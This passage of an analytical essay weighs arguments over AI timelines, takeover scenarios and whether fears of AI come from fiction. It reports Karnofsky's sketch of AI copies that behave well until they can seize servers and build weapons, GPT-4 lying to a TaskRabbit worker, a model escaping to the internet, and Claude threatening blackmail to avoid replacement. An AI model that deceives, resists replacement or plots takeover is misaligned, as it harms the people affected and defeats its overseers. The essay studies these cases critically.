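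Karnofsky gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060, which now looks late. By July 2025 he was saying that people might be "about to" introduce a second advanced species. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Other forecasters expect much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, assuming that it comes this century. This milestone is broader than a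 superhuman AI researcher, which explains some of the gap but probably not twenty years of it.

### MacAskill's objection

The philosopher William MacAskill had already made the most careful case for a very low prior in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He considers the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measures influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them for later. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of about 10 million.

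MacAskill notes that a randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3. Meeting even Karnofsky's reduced burden of 180 to 430 would therefore take about five independent trials that all point the same way. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology deserve much more weight than one such trial.

People overcome tiny priors all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a prior of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet anyone who sees the cards laid out believes in that order. But if the cards come out in perfect sequence, the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that one lives at the hinge of history is similarly "fishy," because bias could easily produce it. Current events are vivid, and people who want action on extinction have a motive to overstate the danger. This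 seems to me a better version of the demand for extraordinary evidence than simply calling the claim large, since it identifies a rival explanation that the evidence has to overcome.

MacAskill concedes that rapid growth is the best argument against his view. If the economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would have to produce 10^19 times its present output for every atom in the galaxy, so the present pace cannot last. People are also more likely to discover whichever invention decides the future when technology advances quickly. But this reasoning applies to the next few centuries or millennia as a whole, so it doesn't single out the present century.

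Mogensen (2022) replies in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that the tiny prior comes from how MacAskill words the claim. MacAskill assumes that humanity survives to fill the galaxy, whereas people who call this a decisive time usually mean that survival is in doubt. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, there is a 10% chance that the million most influential people from now on will come from only those 7.7 billion. That alone makes the prior about 1 in 77,000, at least thirteen orders of magnitude above the lowest figure MacAskill suggests.

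The calculation shows that MacAskill's argument gives no reason to dismiss an extinction scenario, because the argument depends on trillions of people living after us, and they will not exist if humanity dies out soon. The calculation does not show that extinction is likely, since the 10% is an assumption.

MacAskill has since moved toward Karnofsky's position. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said he took the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years quite seriously. He had been informally comparing people who expect broad trends to continue with people who reason about underlying mechanisms, and thought the second group had done better on COVID, solar power and AI. He wished he had kept score more formally, and acknowledged that superforecasters did not share many of his views. He also argued that the next five or ten years are special because investment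 in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

### The charge of vagueness

A critic who had read drafts of the series at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought it too vague to refute. The critic objected that Karnofsky never defines a century's importance in a way that would let anyone compare two centuries, and that he treats a launch in 100,000 years as practically the same as one this century, although the title is about this century. The critic also objected that Karnofsky lists ways in which the present is unusual without showing that they make transformative AI more likely, and suspected that the talk of wildness works as a sales technique, like opening with "this may sound crazy, but..."

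Much of this is fair. The vagueness matters because, as the table above shows, the evidence required ranges from almost none to a ratio in the millions, depending on which claim Karnofsky is defending. He has said that he chose the phrase "most important century" to convey how high the stakes are, and that he would stand by the general idea even if the phrase proved wrong. Another reader urged him to argue only that AI will be a very big deal, because whether something even bigger comes later has little effect on what people should do now. That would have made a better series, since the narrower claim needs far less evidence and is more relevant to catastrophe.

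The critic also borrowed a point from Philip Trammell about arguments that rely on a long chain of plausible but fuzzy steps. Different skeptics drop out at different steps, so believers can always say that most people who studied a given step accepted it. But it is still some evidence against the conclusion that so many people drop out somewhere. Similarly, a listener who laughs at the scenario as science fiction may be right that the chain is too long, even without a good argument.

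### From an unusual century to a catastrophe

None of this shows that transformative AI would be dangerous, since a century could be the most important ever because it went very well. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that the organization's researchers summed up the hypotheses they were investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The 2021 calculations are about the first three.

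In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky asks what would happen if, "for some weird reason," people kept building AI systems that worked together to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky argues that AI no smarter than people could win through sheer numbers. The more usual answer is that a superintelligence would outwit everyone, perhaps by inventing weapons that nobody could counter.

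His argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. With the computing power used for training, its owner could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so their number might soon reach billions.

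Cold Takes suggests that, because people could try to switch the servers off, the AIs would mostly behave well until they had somewhere safe to operate. They might recruit human allies to rent property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do their jobs. From there they could develop biological weapons, build robots or break into military systems. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks but join in quickly once they see a real chance of winning.

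This partly meets Marcus's demand for an account of how AI would defeat humanity, without assuming godlike intelligence, but it is still a sketch. The number of copies depends on rough estimates made in 2022, and if each copy took ten times as much computing power to run as estimated, there would be about 30 million of them. The copies would also exist only on servers, so they would need factories, robots or human helpers to win a war. Karnofsky counts killing, enslaving or forcibly containing humanity as defeat, whereas Marcus wanted to know how every person would die.

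The larger gap in the argument is motive, which Karnofsky deliberately sets aside in the post. He says that anyone who accepts that AI could defeat humanity should already be worried, and should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous instead of why it would. This is a persuasive case for precaution, because few things could end civilization if they tried. But it doesn't show how likely AIs are to try, or whether systems built by rival companies would cooperate. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said AIs would likely have trouble coordinating, though he thought people would be in great trouble if almost all the AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

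He also said there that the best strategy for such an AI might be to act helpfully and honestly and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. If so, an AI that plans to take over is nearly as likely to behave well as one that doesn't, so good behavior offers little reassurance. Good behavior isn't evidence of a plot either, so the case for a hostile motive has to rest on other evidence, such as how developers train these systems or what researchers find inside them.

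## Reasoning from fiction: a charge made by both sides

Some critics suspect that people who worry about AI got the idea of a hostile machine from films. Yudkowsky, who shares the worry, has also objected to reasoning from films. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, the first reply was usually about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. The fallacy is to draw conclusions about the world from invented events as if someone had observed them.

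Fiction can mislead people in subtle ways, even though few of them treat a film as prophecy. A storyteller has to pick one line of events and fill it with detail, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many possibilities or admit to not knowing. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero, boarding an alien ship, carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Once a story has been told, a label like "the *Matrix* scenario" makes its hundreds of separate guesses feel like one idea.

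Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. He suggests that "AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*" is a 100-bit claim, so its odds start at about 1 to 2<sup>100</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are 1 to 4, and five more bits bring them to 8 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the claim worth considering, and someone who begins by asking whether the film will come true is considering it without that evidence.

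Invented events also come to mind the way historical cases do. Viewers of the *Terminator* films knew they were fiction and did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, when Skynet was due to attack. Yet when Yudkowsky says "suppose we build a very smart AI," people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the war had happened on another planet. In October 2026 Steinberg, a Chicago newspaper columnist, asked Google's chatbot Gemini how AI would kill everyone. Gemini answered that the usual scenarios don't look like *The Terminator* or a sudden nuclear strike. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg admits that he had thought of just such a scenario first.

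Films also influence which questions people ask. Someone with *The Matrix* in mind pictures robot armies and wonders who would win. She is less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on how people build the first AIs.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, had described a related distortion in a 2002 paper on human extinction. He called it good-story bias, the tendency to overrate scenarios that make good stories and underrate those that do not. He asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such a film would be dull, he suggested, but its ending may be much more probable than heroes driving off an invasion of robot warriors.

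Good-story bias is therefore hard to use against people like Yudkowsky. It gives a reason to doubt scenarios in which humans fight a long war and have a chance of winning, but he worries about a superintelligence that wins at once. If the bias affects how people judge that scenario, it should make it seem less likely than it is, though this doesn't show that the scenario is likely.

Reasoning from fiction can lead people either to fear AI or to dismiss its risks. Someone who remembers Skynet may worry, or may be reassured because people beat it. City AM's opinion piece *Malevolent superintelligence?* dismisses the paperclip maximizer as "straight out of The Sorcerer's Apprentice, a poem from 1797." In Goethe's poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot stop it. The two stories are similar, but that is no reason to think that people can always stop what they have started.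 Rejecting a claim because it resembles a poem relies on fiction as much as accepting one because of a film does.

### The charge turned around

In a 2016 talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski accused people worried about AI of reasoning from fiction. He called the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope" and compared Bostrom's superintelligence to a genie that grants wishes so literally that people regret them. To make his audience more resistant to such scenarios, he told a story of his own. Researchers build a robot that tells jokes, it spends a weekend improving itself, and on Monday its jokes are so funny that humanity dies laughing. Part of his remedy was better science fiction, by writers such as Stanisław Lem who had lived through war and totalitarian rule.

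Cegłowski's case went beyond the resemblance to science fiction. If people in funny robes arrive with an ironclad argument that a UFO is coming, he said, you can take an inside view and weigh the argument, or an outside view and consider who is making it. His inside arguments owe little to fiction. He argued that a great advantage in intelligence does not guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier. He also expected that people would have to look after an AI for decades before it was coordinated enough to enslave anyone. That timetable looks doubtful now that AI models have broken into real companies.

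The outside view has also changed since 2016. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. They could all be wrong, but anyone who judges the idea by the people who hold it now has to explain why so much of the profession takes it seriously.

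In *More Everything Forever*, the science journalist Becker (2025) makes a historical version of the charge against Silicon Valley's ideas about the future. Interviewed by Hendrix (2025) for *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he traces those ideas to eugenics and Christian millenarianism, "filtered through bad readings of science fiction." One of his examples is the investor Peter Thiel, who told a conference in 2009 that anyone who wanted a menu of things to develop could start with the science fiction of the 1950s and '60s. Thiel's list included "development of the deserts," which Becker thinks probably refers to *Dune*, though the novel hardly presents this as a good idea.

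Thiel was talking about what he would like to build, so the anecdote is better evidence about hopes than about fears. Farrell (2025) makes the link to fears clearer in his review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. He says debate about AI is now dominated by speculative futures that the novelist Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky developed from the 1990s onward, building on older science fiction. He calls the people who argue about these futures a "monocultural community." If he is right, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people would be, but this doesn't show which of their arguments fail. In a hostile review, dw2blog (2025) shares Becker's dislike of the community's self-righteousness but accuses him of refuting weak imitations of the concern about superintelligence.

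Ball blames the companies, arguing in *Prospect* that the AI industry has capitalized on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines. A few weeks earlier, he had granted that Coxon and Hubinger were probably sincere. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) objected to the language, such as reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue," like "some silicon serial killer." Engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. His complaint about the storytelling is fair, though the model still found the route and used it.

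But the companies did not invent the story. Alexander points to a long written debate about superintelligence in October 2013 between Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not yet work in the technology industry.

People worried about AI also turn real experiments into fiction by leaving out details. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines an anecdote that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. In his version, GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, so it hired a person through the site TaskRabbit and lied to him about having poor eyesight. The transcripts show that researchers had told the model to hire someone, supplied the account and a false name, and reminded it what it was doing when it lost track. The model did make up the excuse about its eyesight,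 but the initiative that makes the story frightening came from the researchers.

### Where the idea came from

The early record gives the critics some support. In a 1951 lecture, the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers," since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way described in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, which Sci Phi Journal calls an 1872 satire of Victorian morals. But Turing gave his reasons before he mentioned the novel, and they do not depend on it. He did not mention fiction in another warning from the same year, which Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). There he considered whether people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments."

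Butler's idea also came from biology, not fiction. He read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after moving to New Zealand in 1859, and in 1863 he published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper, titled "Darwin Among the Machines," about how fast machines were developing. He later used the idea in a satirical novel, and Turing took it from there for his lecture.

The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, supplied a mechanism. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes his 1959 prediction that a good enough machine could design an even better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. In 1965 Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and added: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take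 science fiction seriously." Good evidently knew the stories and thought some of them had a point, but he did not use any of them as a premise in his argument about machines designing machines.

An idea can come from a novel and still be true. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and bombs based on that reaction worked. An idea's origin matters when someone treats the story as evidence, as people do when they expect hostile machines only because films have them.

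A simple test is to take the story out and see whether an argument is left. Yudkowsky once failed this test himself in a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much smarter. Somebody cited a character in a Vinge novel who had such a connection and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realized that he too was treating the novel as evidence.

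Instrumental convergence passes, because the strawberries and the paperclips only illustrate it. Passing shows that there is an argument, but the argument may still be unsound. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that instrumental convergence misdescribes intelligence, since a person asked to fetch a cup of coffee does not accumulate all the world's resources to be sure of succeeding. People disagree about whether a very capable AI would be like that person, and films provide no evidence either way.

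### Two extinction stories from 2025

Two of the best-known AI catastrophe scenarios are openly stories. One is *AI 2027*, whose ending Pinker ridiculed. Kokotajlo, Alexander and three coauthors published it in April 2025. It narrates how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and includes an alternative ending in which people keep control. *AI 2027* compares its task to predicting the course of a third world war, and notes that armies still find it useful to game out a war over Taiwan. Kokotajlo and his coauthors say that writing the whole sequence made them notice questions they had missed, and that definite predictions let others judge later who was right.

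The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers' control and eventually releases an engineered disease. They use the story to make an abstract argument concrete, not to forecast actual events, and they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the path. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He cannot predict its moves, since he would then be able to play as well as it does, but he can predict that it will beat you.

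Without its story, *AI 2027* still has forecasts of computing power and of how quickly AI could speed up AI research, which anyone can compare with events. The book still argues that developers grow AI systems without being able to choose their aims, and that people would lose to a superintelligence with different aims. Critics have attacked that argument directly, which is the right way to object to it. Collier's *More Was Possible* finds premises that the book doesn't fully explain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that it offers almost no empirical evidence, though they run an AI company, Mechanize, and so have an interest in the answer. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* observes that the book draws on Yudkowsky's background in fan fiction, which may explain its style but has no bearing on whether AI will kill people.

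One coherent story of how a catastrophe could happen is enough to rebut the claim that it is impossible, so a story is a reasonable reply to Marcus, who asked how everyone would die. But a story cannot show that the events it describes are likely. Each added detail tends to make the story more vivid and never makes it more probable.

Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

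**0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.107**

or about 11%. A reader could find every step convincing and still be right to bet heavily against the story. The answer is sensitive to the numbers, since ten steps at 95% each give about 60%.

But 11% is the probability of that one story and not of a catastrophe. Suppose there are twenty different routes to catastrophe, no two of which can both happen, and each has a 1% chance. The chance that one of them happens is

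**20 × 0.01 = 0.20**

or 20%. A skeptic could examine all twenty scenarios, correctly call each one very unlikely, and wrongly conclude that there was little to worry about.

Adding up the routes can also mislead, because they usually share a premise. If all twenty require an AI that wants to disempower humanity, and the chance of such an AI is only 2%, then their combined probability cannot exceed 2%. Describing more routes therefore doesn't answer a critic who doubts that an AI would want to disempower humanity.

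### Stories that change what happens

Fiction can also affect the events it describes, for example through public opinion. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used a survey experiment to study American attitudes to "killer robots," weapons that select and attack targets without human control. People who had seen more films with frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. The films may have caused the opposition, but this is only a correlation, and people who watch a lot of science fiction could differ from others in many ways. Either way, the finding is evidence about what voters will accept rather than what the weapons will do.

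The other way is through the AI models themselves, which learn from enormous amounts of text, including stories about hostile machines. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 describes an early version that sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in a set of fictional scenarios. The company had written the scenarios for an earlier experiment, and transcripts of that experiment had ended up in the training data. In another experiment that year, Anthropic researchers trained models on made-up documents describing Claude as tending to cheat on its tasks. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, but the models began to cheat more. Standard training afterward removed the worst of this behavior.

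In 2026 Anthropic applied this explanation to a well-known test in which Claude threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The company said it believed the behavior came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Tice and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*, training fairly small language models from scratch and varying how the training text described AI. Models trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

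None of this isolates the effect of science fiction, because text about dangerous AI also includes news reports, research papers and essays by people like Yudkowsky. Nobody has shown how much of the effect comes from novels and film scripts. If stories do contribute, a scenario's resemblance to fiction would be much weaker evidence that a worried person took it from fiction, since the model could have learned the behavior from those stories, and so a weaker reason to dismiss the scenario.

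Learning to act like Skynet doesn't teach a model how to defeat anyone, so it affects the likelihood of hostile behavior much more than the likelihood of extinction. Such a model can still do harm without intending to. Mitchell, who doubts that today's systems want anything, warned that giving them access to things like bank accounts could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing."

The same explanation weakens the worried side's case. If Claude resorted to blackmail because its training data described machines that do such things, the test is poor evidence of instrumental convergence, and developers could reduce the behavior by changing the training data.
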